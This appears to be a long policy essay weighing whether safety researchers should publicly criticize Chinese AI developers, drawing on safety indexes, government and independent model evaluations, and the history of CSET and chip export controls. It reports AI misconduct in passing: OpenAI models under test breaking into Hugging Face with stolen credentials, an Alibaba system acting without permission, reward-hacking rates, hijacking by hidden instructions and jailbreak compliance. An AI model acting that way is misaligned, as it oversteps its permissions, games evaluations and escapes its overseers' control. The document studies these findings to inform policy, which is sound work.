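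The argument also depends on some Chinese developers publishing less about safety than their American rivals. They do, according to the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts grade nine companies. Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek have no equivalent of the five American companies' safety frameworks, which set out the dangers a company watches for and what it will do if it finds them. Neither DeepSeek's documentation for V4 nor Alibaba's for Qwen 3.5 Max mentions tests for biological, chemical or cyber risks. Zhipu published GLM-5's score at finding software vulnerabilities, but as a measure of ability rather than part of a risk assessment.

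The argument continues that silence about all this misleads people, and that critics lose credibility once someone notices. Whether silence misleads depends on what readers expect. Nobody who reads a paper about Claude assumes that DeepSeek must be fine. But a ranking of the world's leading developers that left out DeepSeek would give that impression, and so might a critic who reviewed every major American release and skipped Kimi K3. The loss of credibility is plausible, though nobody appears to have measured it. An opponent of American regulation would want to show that its supporters knew about a worse Chinese model and said nothing.

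The argument lacks evidence that many safety researchers keep quiet about Chinese developers. The Future of Life Institute, for example, campaigns against the race to superintelligence and still gave DeepSeek a failing grade.

### Influence as a reason to be selective

One defence of staying silent about Chinese developers is that critics should speak where they can change something. An American researcher can testify in Sacramento and may know people at the American labs, but has neither advantage in Hangzhou.

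Suppose the researcher has time for one report. A report on an American company has a one in ten chance of getting a fault fixed. A report on a Chinese company has a one in fifty chance, but that company's fault would do three times as much harm because its model's weights are public. If the American fault would do one unit of harm, the American report prevents 0.1 units on average and the Chinese report 0.06, so the researcher should write about the American company. These numbers are invented, and they count only the harm prevented by developers' fixes. If the Chinese report also warned enough foreign users to prevent another 0.05 units, it would prevent more harm than the American one.

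Nationality isn't always a good guide to influence, either. The Future of Life Institute sent all nine companies the same survey in April 2026. Zhipu answered it, but xAI did not, for the first time since the index began. xAI's overall score also fell to 0.65, from 1.17 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) half a year earlier. Answering a survey is a small concession, but this suggests the institute had more influence over a company in Beijing than over one in its own country.

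Having little influence over Chinese companies can justify spending less time on them, but it can't justify judging them more gently. A researcher can decline to test Kimi K3 without passing judgment on it, but anyone who does test it shouldn't call a safeguard acceptable if it would be unacceptable in Grok.

### Pairs of companies

xAI and Zhipu made the same promise. Both signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, which asked companies to identify red lines for dangerous capabilities and plan what to do if a model crossed them. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit, as Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reports. Two years later xAI had a framework, but the index's reviewers considered its thresholds "effectively non-binding" because the company hadn't settled who would act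 on them. Zhipu had no framework at all. The reviewers gave xAI a D and Zhipu a D−. Someone who criticizes xAI for a hollow document has no grounds for passing over Zhipu, which didn't write one.

xAI and DeepSeek have both left gaps in their safety reporting. xAI published nothing on whether Grok can do AI research by itself, a skill that could speed up AI development beyond anyone's control. But it did report biological and cyber tests of Grok 4.1, however thin, whereas DeepSeek reported none for V4. The reviewers gave them a D− and an F for risk assessment, so the small difference in grade reflects a small difference in conduct. On whistleblowers, where neither company has published a policy, both received an F for governance. If a company released a powerful model tomorrow without any safety report, the criticism should read the same whether the company was Meta or DeepSeek, because in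 either case nobody outside would know whether the model helps with bioweapons.

Open-weight models allow a third comparison. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* summarizes tests of AI agents that Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, published in late 2026. Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the worst at resisting hijacking by hidden instructions, and attackers compromised it 94.3% of the time within 15 attempts. Open models from Nvidia, Zhipu and Moonshot were all among the worst for reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, had in mind a company that wants to run an open model on its own machines and needs to know whether it is reasonably safe by default. That company faces the same danger whether the model comes from California or Beijing. Critics would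 therefore apply a double standard if they called Moonshot's Kimi reckless and Nemotron a handy tool, or if they condemned Nemotron and went easy on Kimi.

### Grading nine companies on one scale

The AI Safety Index grades Chinese and American companies together, using 37 indicators in six domains. One of its seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, works in Beijing. The overall scores run from 0 to 4.3. The table below includes two of the domains. Risk assessment covers the tests a company reports, and current harms covers safety benchmarks and real incidents.

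| Company | Country | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | US | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | US-owned | 2.08 | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | US | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | D− |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | 1.12 | 0.88 | F | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.98 | 0.87 | F | C− |
| xAI | US | 1.17 | 0.65 | D− | F |
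| DeepSeek | China | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | D− |
| Mistral | France | not graded | 0.33 | F | F |

The institute calls inadequate safety "a global problem, not a regional one", since the United States, China and Europe each have one company with a failing grade. That is true of the failing grades, but it slightly understates how far behind the Chinese companies are, since none of them comes near the top three. The American companies average 1.78 and the Chinese ones 0.74. Leaving out OpenAI and Anthropic, as the host of The Cognitive Revolution suggested, lowers the American average to 1.33, so a bit more than half of the gap remains. The gap nearly closes only if Google is left out as well.

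Most of the gap comes from what companies report. If we convert the letter grades back into numbers, the American companies average about 1.8 for risk assessment and the Chinese companies average zero. For current harms, the averages are about 1.5 and 1.4, and Zhipu and Alibaba both score higher than Meta. The institute concedes that it is hard to tell poor disclosure from poor practice, because companies control what they disclose.

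The near-tie on current harms may make the Chinese companies look better than they are. The reviewers took into account wrongful-death lawsuits involving OpenAI's and Google's products, and foreigners would have more trouble finding similar cases in China. Other indicators put Chinese companies at a disadvantage. Three of the ten in the information-sharing domain concern schemes set up by the G7, the European Union, and the British and South Korean governments, and a fourth is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. A Chinese company can lose marks on these without its models being any more dangerous.

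### Promises and legal duties

The four largest American developers have weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous, which was the headline of Axios' report on the index, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). They deserve criticism for this. But judging companies only by their own promises would mean treating Anthropic more harshly than DeepSeek simply because DeepSeek promised less, and would encourage developers to promise nothing.

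DeepSeek did, however, sign the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, which a think tank under China's industry ministry announced in December 2024 with 17 Chinese companies as signatories. Singer found that they closely resemble the Seoul text, sometimes word for word. Both include red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, and openness about what models can and can't do. The Chinese version says more about data security and has a line on open-source projects, but it leaves out the red lines that are central to the Seoul text. Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it was embracing AI. Critics can hold DeepSeek to the Chinese commitments but not to the Seoul text, which it never signed. V4's documentation includes no risk tests, which is hard to reconcile with the openness DeepSeek promised.

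Chinese companies also have legal duties that a foreign reader may not know about, so the institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese law. It admits it isn't obvious whether companies are more likely to follow their own voluntary commitments, which are common in America, or draft laws and government standards, which are common in China. A company that breaks the binding rules can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its turnover, or lose its licence. In late 2025, the host of The Cognitive Revolution called China's testing requirements for consumer chatbots stronger than any American requirement, though about on par with what the leading American companies did anyway.

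No binding national rule in China explicitly addresses the most severe risks. A draft standard from Shanghai lists bioweapons, deception and self-replication among the dangers of large models, but calls for testing only whether a model helps with cyberattacks. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release new frontier models.

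A developer that publishes nothing about bioweapons risk could therefore be breaking the law in California but not in Hangzhou. That difference affects how much we blame the company, but not what we say about the model, since obeying Chinese law doesn't make it safer for foreign users. Chinese developers also mostly show their test results to a regulator rather than the public, so outsiders will see less of their work even if they did just as much testing.

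American practice has also changed since flyingpenguin pointed out that the United States had no national AI safety regulations. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in 2026 OpenAI limited the preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the government wanted time to assess it, and that the government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict two models over their cyber capabilities. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December Congress had three serious bills to set up a regulator that could block dangerous models, and that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

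The US and Chinese governments both now check some models before public release. Chinese officials mostly look for political content, while the American interventions in 2026 were largely about cyberattacks, so each country's regulators would miss much of what the other's catch.

### Testing open models against each other

Tests avoid some of the problems with documents, because anyone can run them on an open-weight model, whatever its developer has published. But most leading Chinese models are open and most leading American ones are closed, so a comparison between the countries easily turns into a comparison between open and closed models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, for example, uses Zhipu's GLM-5.2 as its open model and reports that it is a few months behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models in ability and much further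 behind in safety.

When researchers compare open models, the safety ranking doesn't follow the developers' nationality. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports how well families of open models withstood various attacks. OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Google's Gemma were the safest. The most vulnerable came from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Mistral. DeepSeek's were smaller models that it had trained on R1's outputs. Even two versions of Qwen3-Next with the same base model, one of which reasons at length before it answers, performed very differently on safety.

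*aiXamine* (2026) gives American open models a clearer lead. Microsoft's Phi-4, OpenAI's larger GPT-OSS model and Google's Gemma 4 did best at refusing harmful requests, while Alibaba's Qwen3.5 was nearly perfect on several tests and noticeably weaker on two. Averaged over nine measures of safety, security and privacy, DeepSeek's R1 scored 76.9, close to the 78.0 of OpenAI's older GPT-4o. One of the small models trained on R1's outputs scored only 56.2. An updated R1 had done far worse than its American rivals in CAISI's jailbreaking tests, so a reader who saw only one of these evaluations would get a misleading idea of DeepSeek.

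Chinese models also differ from one another in how safely they answer in Chinese. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compares answers to the same Chinese-language questions, some reworded to get past safeguards. About 28% of answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and 24% of those from DeepSeek-V3.2 were unsafe, while Qwen3.5 and a model from the Shanghai company MiniMax did substantially better. Gray Swan found even wider differences among closed American models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on 0.8% of the reward-hacking tests, xAI's Grok 4.7 on 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on 62.8%.

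These results are a good reason not to generalize about Chinese models. A critic can fairly say that Kimi K2.5 gives unsafe answers more often than Qwen3.5. But saying that Chinese models are unsafe blames Alibaba, which makes Qwen, for the behavior of Moonshot's Kimi, and it excuses xAI and Nvidia.

### When American agents broke in

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, apparently because the company might hold the answers to the test. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and further security flaws to reach part of its live systems. Logan Graham, who runs the team at Anthropic that looks for dangerous abilities in its models, told his staff to remember it as "the first true AI safety incident." OpenAI had the second-highest score in the index that month.

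The index also mentions an incident in which an Alibaba system acted without permission. Reviewers credited the company with having dealt with it properly.

Anyone who cites Chinese carelessness as a reason for alarm also has to count the Hugging Face attack, which rules out treating loss of control as a danger that comes mainly from China. The attack doesn't cancel out Kimi K3's weak safeguards, because losing control of a model during testing is a different failure from releasing one that helps criminals. It also doesn't show that Chinese laboratories contain their models better, since outsiders might never hear about a similar accident at DeepSeek.

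Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack because the safeguards on the leading American models had got in the way. The loose safeguards that testers count against GLM-5.2 may have made it useful to the victim. A fair comparison therefore has to count refusals of legitimate work as well as unsafe answers, as *Who Judges the Judges?* does for its four Chinese models.

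## Whether silence leaves the subject to national-security voices

If safety researchers stopped criticizing Chinese developers, legislators, government testers and rival companies would carry on. A researcher who keeps quiet therefore gives up a say in how Washington understands Chinese AI, and the subject stays on the agenda anyway. This argument against silence is also a reconstruction from related writing, and it has three premises:

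1. Criticism of Chinese AI will continue whatever safety researchers do.
2. If they abstain, it will come only from people who favour confrontation.
3. When they take part, the criticism becomes more accurate or less hostile.

The closest thing to a test of the last premise is the history of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. People worried about AI catastrophes funded CSET so that Washington would get better advice on AI. Much of that advice concerned China, though CSET was not set up to grade the safety of Chinese developers.

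### The disputed record of CSET

The foundation Open Philanthropy gave $55 million in January 2019 to launch CSET. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* says the foundation thought national-security and foreign-policy circles were "often overly focused on technological superiority", which doesn't prevent accidents. It feared that pursuing superiority single-mindedly could make accidents and arms races much more likely. The risks it listed for the grant included CSET bringing on premature regulation, but not feeding the rivalry with China.

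The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) soon corrected an inflated claim about the Chinese government's spending on AI. In 2018 a US Air Force general said this spending would reach $70 billion by 2020, up from an estimated $12 billion in 2017. The figure helped spread the fear that America was losing an arms race, though MIT Technology Review called its origin "something of a mystery".

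In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, Acharya and Arnold (2019) checked the claim against public budgets. China's finance ministry reported spending of $9.4 billion on basic research and $53.9 billion on applied research and development in 2018. From samples of grants and funding calls, Acharya and Arnold estimated that AI made up 1–3% of the first sum and 3–10% of the second, or $1.7 billion to $5.7 billion in total. They put military AI spending at no more than $2.7 billion, even assuming that all the science spending the ministry hadn't itemized was for defence. From these rough figures, they concluded with low to moderate confidence that China had spent a few billion dollars on AI that year, and with more confidence that it wasn't spending tens of billions a year.

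The 2018 estimate can't strictly refute the 2020 forecast, but even from the estimate's upper bounds, spending would have had to grow more than eightfold in two years to reach the forecast.

The correction had a mixed reception. MIT Technology Review reported that the numbers "directly oppose the prevailing narrative", and later had to make its wording about military spending more cautious. The Next Web's *Why China's 'military AI budget' is irrelevant* (2019) dismissed comparing military budgets because "all AI is military AI", and no budget breakdown will reassure readers who believe that.

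Helen Toner, who helped found CSET, later disputed the argument that regulation would let China overtake the United States. According to CSET's summary of her Foreign Affairs essay, she called the fear overblown because Chinese developers lagged and their language models relied heavily on American research. But another CSET study, reported by the South China Morning Post and based on more than 18,300 public contracts, found that China's military might be spending as much on AI as America's, or more.

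Critics link CSET to the October 2022 export controls. Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) argued that longtermists, who give great weight to humanity's distant future, were key players in the decision to impose them. A follow-up, Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), said there was every sign that CSET had carefully directed the rules.

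Most of the evidence concerns who held which job. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, urged a House committee in September 2020 to support multilateral controls on chip-making equipment. Saif Khan, a CSET researcher, told the Senate in March 2021 that export controls would help democracies lead in advanced chips. He joined the National Security Council the next month. In *DeepSeek vs Deep State*, Davis identifies two more promoters of the controls, Emily Weinstein and Will Hunt, as senior advisers in the Commerce Department.

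The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) adds that Matheny held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022 and brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university. Semafor later called him one of the key architects of the controls.

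The same article reports that Open Philanthropy supplied almost all of CSET's funding, $97 million between 2019 and 2021. (The foundation's own list of grants for those years totals about $102 million.) Most of the foundation's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the chip controls. In 2025 he moved his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

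Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had complied with all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff." The newspaper concedes that these ties don't show that CSET or its donors dictated anyone's opinions, since donors often support people who already agree with them. The ties don't show that the controls depended on CSET either. Eric Schmidt's commission had also recommended tighter controls (though Matheny sat on it), and Jacobin acknowledges that many commentators attribute the controls to ordinary protectionism and hostility to China.

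The two accounts of CSET are compatible. Its researchers told officials that China was spending less than they feared and was further behind, and some of those researchers also recommended keeping it behind. In Senate testimony, Khan also asked the United States to look for ways to collaborate with China and avoid "races to the bottom." People who worry about AI risk still disagree about whether the controls are hawkish, since they slow China down without speeding America up. So CSET probably made the debate more accurate, but there is little sign that it made American policy less hostile.

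### Who would go on criticizing

The criticism would almost certainly continue. In April 2026 the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Two months later Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to the White House about reports that it had told CAISI to stop publishing test results.

Budd (2026) praised CAISI for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones, and for finding flaws in DeepSeek's models so that businesses could "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms." The dangers he mentioned were the theft of American technology, malicious prompts and poisoned data. He did not mention bioweapons or loss of control.

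His letter also uses the DeepSeek findings in a way that an advocate of a slowdown might welcome. Budd framed them in terms of American leadership, but he used them to defend public testing by a government body that evaluates American models too. Seven of his colleagues had used findings about DeepSeek mainly to ask about espionage.

The table gives examples of what each kind of critic has said, and how far it concerned catastrophic risk.

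| Critic | Examples | Main subjects | Catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators | The seven senators' letter; Budd's letter | Espionage, security flaws, American leadership | Bioweapon instructions, cited from a newspaper |
| CAISI | Tests of DeepSeek and Kimi models | Capability gap, hijacking, jailbreaks, censorship | Ability to carry out cyberattacks |
| Security companies | Wiz's report on an exposed DeepSeek database | Leaked data | None |
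| Rival companies | Amodei on DeepSeek; OpenAI's comments to the White House | Chip controls, democracy against autocracy | Amodei's warning about bioweapons |
| Safety groups | The Future of Life Institute's index | Risk assessments, safety frameworks | Biological, chemical and cyber risks; loss of control |

Outside the safety groups, most criticism of Chinese AI developers is about spying, insecure software or who is ahead, though this rests on a few examples and nobody appears to have counted. Cyberattacks get a good deal of attention, bioweapons much less, and the risk of a Chinese developer losing control of a model almost none. If the safety groups stayed silent, the best-known critic on bioweapons would be Amodei, the head of a rival company.

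### Whether only hawks would be left

Plenty of critics who don't favour confrontation would remain. UK AISI and companies that sell security testing both test Chinese models, and a state-affiliated think tank in Beijing has faulted Chinese coding models for weak safeguards. Hawkish forums also sometimes invite people who reject the usual race narrative. At the April hearing, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the testimony published as *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026). Chan had told Transformer that Chinese developers are "racing along other axes of progress: efficiency, adoption, and physical integration", which is very different from what the hearing's title suggests.

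A weaker version of the premise holds. The researchers most likely to heed a request for silence are those who dislike the race narrative, so their silence would leave a more hawkish group of critics. Suppose ten people regularly criticize Chinese developers and six of them favour confrontation. If three of the other four go quiet, the number of critics falls by 30%, but the share who favour confrontation rises from 60% to about 86%.

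Whether that is an improvement depends on how officials use what they read. A senator who wants one quotation about DeepSeek will find it among seven critics as easily as among ten, so the drop in volume achieves little. But a committee aide who reads everything before drafting a bill will now hear from one sceptic of confrontation instead of four. The case for silence therefore depends on the amount of criticism mattering more than the mix of views, though probably neither matters much to officials who have already decided.

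### Corrections that travel badly

Even if the mix of voices matters, researchers also have to improve the debate by joining it. When the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for an AGI Manhattan Project in 2024, one of its commissioners, Jacob Helberg, claimed that China was racing towards AGI. A critic searched the 793-page report for evidence and, as the critic recalls in a comment on *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, found only a handful of references to AGI, all in the sections recommending a race. Reuters had carried Helberg's claim unchallenged in a 300-word story that many more people would read than the report.

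After DeepSeek's success, that critic was accused of underestimating China. The critic replied that the original criticism was only that the commission had offered no evidence, not that China definitely wasn't racing. A correction that narrow can remain true when the facts change. Toner's argument that China lagged was more persuasive to a worried legislator, but it holds up less well now that Kimi K3 has come close to the American models.

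The corrections also did not stop opponents of AI regulation from using the argument. In June 2026 the Carnegie Endowment wrote that they still constantly invoked competition with China, and it expected them to do so against any attempt to strengthen Trump's order on testing models or to pass more lasting laws.

These cases all concern budgets, capabilities or intentions. A direct test of the premise would be a case where a safety researcher persuaded a committee that someone had exaggerated the danger of a Chinese model, but no clear example has come to light. Even CAISI's disclaimers about its first DeepSeek report didn't restrain Lutnick.

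### Lending authority to the other side

Some critics of AI safety think that taking part in the debate is actively harmful. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and safety organizations have used a supposed arms race with China, along with speculative existential risks, to justify weaker safety standards for military AI. They are writing about weapons and intelligence systems, so applying their argument to criticism of DeepSeek is an inference, though it fits fairly well.

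Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on civilian nuclear power, treated "how safe is safe enough?" as a question for society. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people, comparable to the ordinary risks people accept. He thought that in a democracy, the technologist's job ends with measuring the risk, and elected representatives and regulators decide how much to allow. America set its nuclear standards this way during an arms race with the Soviet Union.

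Khlaaf and West say that AI developers have taken over both jobs. Engineers traditionally write a safety case to show, with evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. AI companies have borrowed the term for looser claims, such as that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without saying what counts as a failure or how likely one is allowed to be. General benchmarks have a similar weakness, because a score on a set of puzzles doesn't show that a model is fit to choose targets. Khlaaf and West argue that such scores mainly serve to advertise an American technological lead.

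Comparisons between Chinese and American models can do the same to a safety finding. In CAISI's jailbreaking tests, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of malicious requests, and the American models complied with 8%. That 8% looks excellent by comparison, but it would get the lowest of four grades on the engineering scale that Khlaaf and West reproduce, which is for safety functions that fail between 1% and 10% of the time when called on. The highest grade allows at most one failure in 10,000. Engineers didn't design that scale for deliberate attacks, so the match is loose. Still, a legislator who reads the comparison may conclude that American models are safe, when it shows only that they are safer than DeepSeek's.

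Even honest researchers can contribute to this. Matt Sheehan and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Transformer, say that Washington officials often ask them who is winning the AI race, making it one of the questions they hear most. A researcher who answers accurately still helps make that the central question. It is also hard in Washington to argue both that AI will be enormously powerful and that there is no hurry to beat China to it, so people who want to keep their influence may quietly stop making the second argument. That could explain some of CSET's path, but so could Matheny's own national-security background, which was one of the foundation's reasons for backing him.

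The co-option argument is strongest against researchers who take jobs or money from the security establishment, or who let it choose what they measure. It is much weaker against someone who publishes an independent test. Khlaaf and West, who are critics of co-option, complain that AI developers receive too little independent scrutiny, so their argument does not support reducing it. They also appeal to national security to persuade Washington, warning that careless adoption of AI could put the United States at a disadvantage against China.

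### What officials believe when they hear nothing reliable

Silence also does harm if officials fill the gap with guesses. The $70 billion figure shows how easily that happens. For over a year there was no serious alternative estimate, and the figure suited people who already thought China was spending heavily on AI.

Policymakers can guess wrong about Chinese AI safety in either direction. An official who has heard only that Chinese companies ignore danger may conclude that no agreement is worth trying. That official won't know that Chinese regulators make companies retrain chatbots before release, or that the regulators look mostly for political content. Sheehan warned in Transformer that policymakers have an increasingly unrealistic picture of China's priorities, and they have less reason to revise it when they hear less from people who study the country.

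An official could just as easily assume Chinese developers are harmless because they are behind. American Affairs notes that DeepSeek took the United States by surprise in January 2025, and a surprised government tends to turn to whatever policies its advisers already wanted, such as tighter chip controls or less regulation. Officials who believe Chinese models are harmless also won't prepare for the release of open weights that help people carry out cyberattacks or make pathogens. Safety advocates would encourage this mistake if they published only the reassuring part of what they know to avoid helping the hawks.

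The public can't count on the government to fill the gap. According to Budd, in June 2026 Trump ordered the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. The director of the National Security Agency decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. If the White House also told CAISI to stop publishing, the ban was brief or incomplete, because CAISI's assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI came out four weeks after Budd wrote. But a body that needs the administration's permission to publish shouldn't be the only source of public evidence, especially for readers outside the United States, and independent tests are most valuable when that permission is in doubt.

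### What would decide it

The argument against silence depends on the claim that researchers improve the debate by joining it. Criticism of Chinese AI will continue without them, and it hardly matters that some of the remaining critics wouldn't be hawks. Silence is a mistake if researchers' participation makes officials better informed or less inclined to race. But if officials mostly cite the research to support positions they already hold, researchers would lose little influence by staying out, although users of the models would still lose the researchers' warnings.

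CSET's history suggests that taking part in the debate makes it more accurate, but doesn't show how taking part affects hostility. Historians could reduce that uncertainty by asking the officials who wrote the 2022 controls what they would have done without CSET's research. They could also trace the $70 billion claim through speeches, hearings and budget requests before and after December 2019. If officials kept repeating it at the same rate, the best-documented correction in this debate reached the press but not the officials it was meant for.

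An experiment could directly test the effect of safety findings. Researchers could give one group of congressional aides a hawkish claim about a Chinese model, a second group the same claim with an independent safety researcher's account of the same tests, and a third group only the researcher's account. They could then ask all the aides how dangerous the model is and whether American companies need fewer rules. If the aides who read both were better informed but more eager to race than those who read only the claim, that would be the best evidence so far for the co-option argument.

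## Ways of criticizing that limit the political cost

A researcher publishing a fault in a Chinese model must choose which other models to test, whom to name and whom to tell first. Some choices give officials less material for arguments about beating China. Most of these also have a drawback, usually that someone doesn't get information they needed.

| Form of criticism | What it preserves | What it gives up |
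|---|---|---|
| Testing all developers on one scale and publishing together | A like-for-like comparison | Speed, and detail about any one model |
| Naming the company and not the country | A warning that users can act on | Little, unless a national law or policy caused the fault |
| Telling the developer first | Time to fix the fault before attackers learn of it | An earlier warning to users |
| Publishing anonymized results | Evidence of a general problem, and companies' willingness to take part | Pressure on the worst developer |
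| Testing jointly with other governments | Expertise and credibility beyond one capital | Speed, and control over the wording |
| Relying on Chinese evaluators | Credibility in Beijing | Control over what they test and publish |
| Stating which policy the finding supports | A record for anyone correcting a misquotation | Some appearance of neutrality |

A report can assess Chinese and American developers together. The Future of Life Institute grades nine companies in one table, so anyone who looks up DeepSeek's grade will also see xAI's. But the index comes out only twice a year, so a model released a week after one edition can't be covered until the next.

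It is hard to leave a developer's country out of a criticism. In July 2026, CAISI (2026) published an assessment of GLM-5.2, Zhipu's open-weight model. The model's safeguards let it help develop cyber exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models. But GLM-5.2 seemed better than other Chinese open-weight models at resisting hijacking and jailbreaks. Reporting both kinds of result is fair to Zhipu and useful to customers. CAISI still sorted the comparison models by country, and the chart on its announcement page plots the best American models against the best Chinese ones.

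CAISI could have compared GLM-5.2 with open-weight models from any country. It notes that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. This applies to Nvidia's models as well as Zhipu's. UK AISI distinguishes between open-weight and closed models.

Critics can easily tell the developer about a fault first and publish it later, but they do have to publish it. According to UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute tested more than 30 models in about two years and shared the results mainly within government and with AI companies. This lets a developer fix a fault quietly, but users who never hear about it are no better off than if the testers had said nothing.

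A private warning about an open-weight model is most useful before release, because a later fix doesn't reach the copies people already have. CAISI and UK AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. That October, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* carried the headline "Kimi curbs cyber offense". The timing would fit a response to the assessment, though Moonshot may have had other reasons.

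### What CAICT publishes and what it withholds

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the think tank under China's industry ministry, has used anonymity more than any other tester of Chinese models. In July 2025 it released ratings of 15 coding models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. One model was a controllable risk, three were low risk, nine were medium and two were high. CAICT named the three companies but anonymized most of the results, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports. (ChinAI is a newsletter in which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding translates Chinese writing on AI.)

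CAICT published the full results that November. Concordia AI reports that people without expertise got working attack code from the models in 32.7% of attempts, and that 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of the more advanced prompt attacks. They resisted only 53.7% of the time when asked to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes.

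Anonymity protects CAICT's relations with the companies. CAICT runs the secretariat of China's AI industry alliance, through which it recruits companies for its tests. It also led the release of new voluntary safety commitments in Shanghai in July 2025. According to Secrss' *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), CAICT promised to put these into practice with the signatories through disclosure and testing. CAICT depends on companies for all of this work, so it has good reason not to humiliate them. It didn't need their permission for the coding tests, though, because all 15 models were open source.

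In mid-2025, ChinAI's *Abandoned?* looked at three Chinese safety benchmarks and found that CAICT was still publishing new results every quarter, while the other two had not been updated for about a year and a half. CAICT's testing may have lasted because companies find anonymous tests easier to accept, but its backing from a ministry could explain this just as well.

The public can't act on test results that leave out the models' names. A software company that reads about an unnamed high-risk model doesn't know which one to avoid. CAICT also reported that a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content at three times the earlier rate when attackers tried to induce it. Without the model's name, outsiders can't repeat the test or check whether the developer has fixed the problem.

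CAICT's anonymity also hides the models' names but not their nationality, which matters more to the race narrative. Every company in the test was Chinese, so nationality is the one fact readers can attach to the scores. An American senator could still say that a Chinese government think tank rated 11 of 15 Chinese coding models as medium or high risk. Anonymity doesn't fully protect the companies either. Nine of the models were Alibaba's, and only four of the 15 did better than medium, so at least five of Alibaba's must have been medium or high risk.

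CAICT invited companies to register for a new round of tests in June and July 2026, after which it would issue certificates and publish results. The tests cover AI agents and smartphones as well as coding models. Buyers would learn the names of some companies that passed, but a company that expects to fail can decline to register.

Anonymity makes more sense in other cases. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, anonymized the scores from its Chinese-language safety test because the test was unfinished, according to its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*. That reason no longer applies once the test is ready. Names also matter less when the finding is a trend. A main finding of UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is that models can complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from under 5% in late 2023. A legislator deciding whether to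 fund more testing can use that figure without knowing which company's model came first.

### What Concordia AI publishes

Concordia AI, which works in the same city as CAICT, names the models it tests. In late 2025 it launched a public platform that tracks models from 15 developers around the world for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* summarizes the first results. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk scores in all four areas. Scores for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax got worse and then improved in three of the four areas. Risk scores rose most steeply for xAI's Grok in loss of control and for Tencent's Hunyuan in biological risk.

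A Beijing consultancy reported that two American companies had the safest models, and flagged rapidly rising risk in one American and one Chinese model family. People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, covered the consultancy's platform, so naming Chinese companies evidently didn't make it politically unacceptable.

Concordia presented many of its other findings as weaknesses that most developers share. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 40% of the models refused more than four fifths of the prompts, and on another only 15% did. Only 40% scored above 80 out of 100 in a test of 31 jailbreaking methods. None of these figures is specific to China, though the summary adds that only Claude and GPT stayed above 80 throughout. Someone could still use that to promote American AI by leaving out Grok, another American model.

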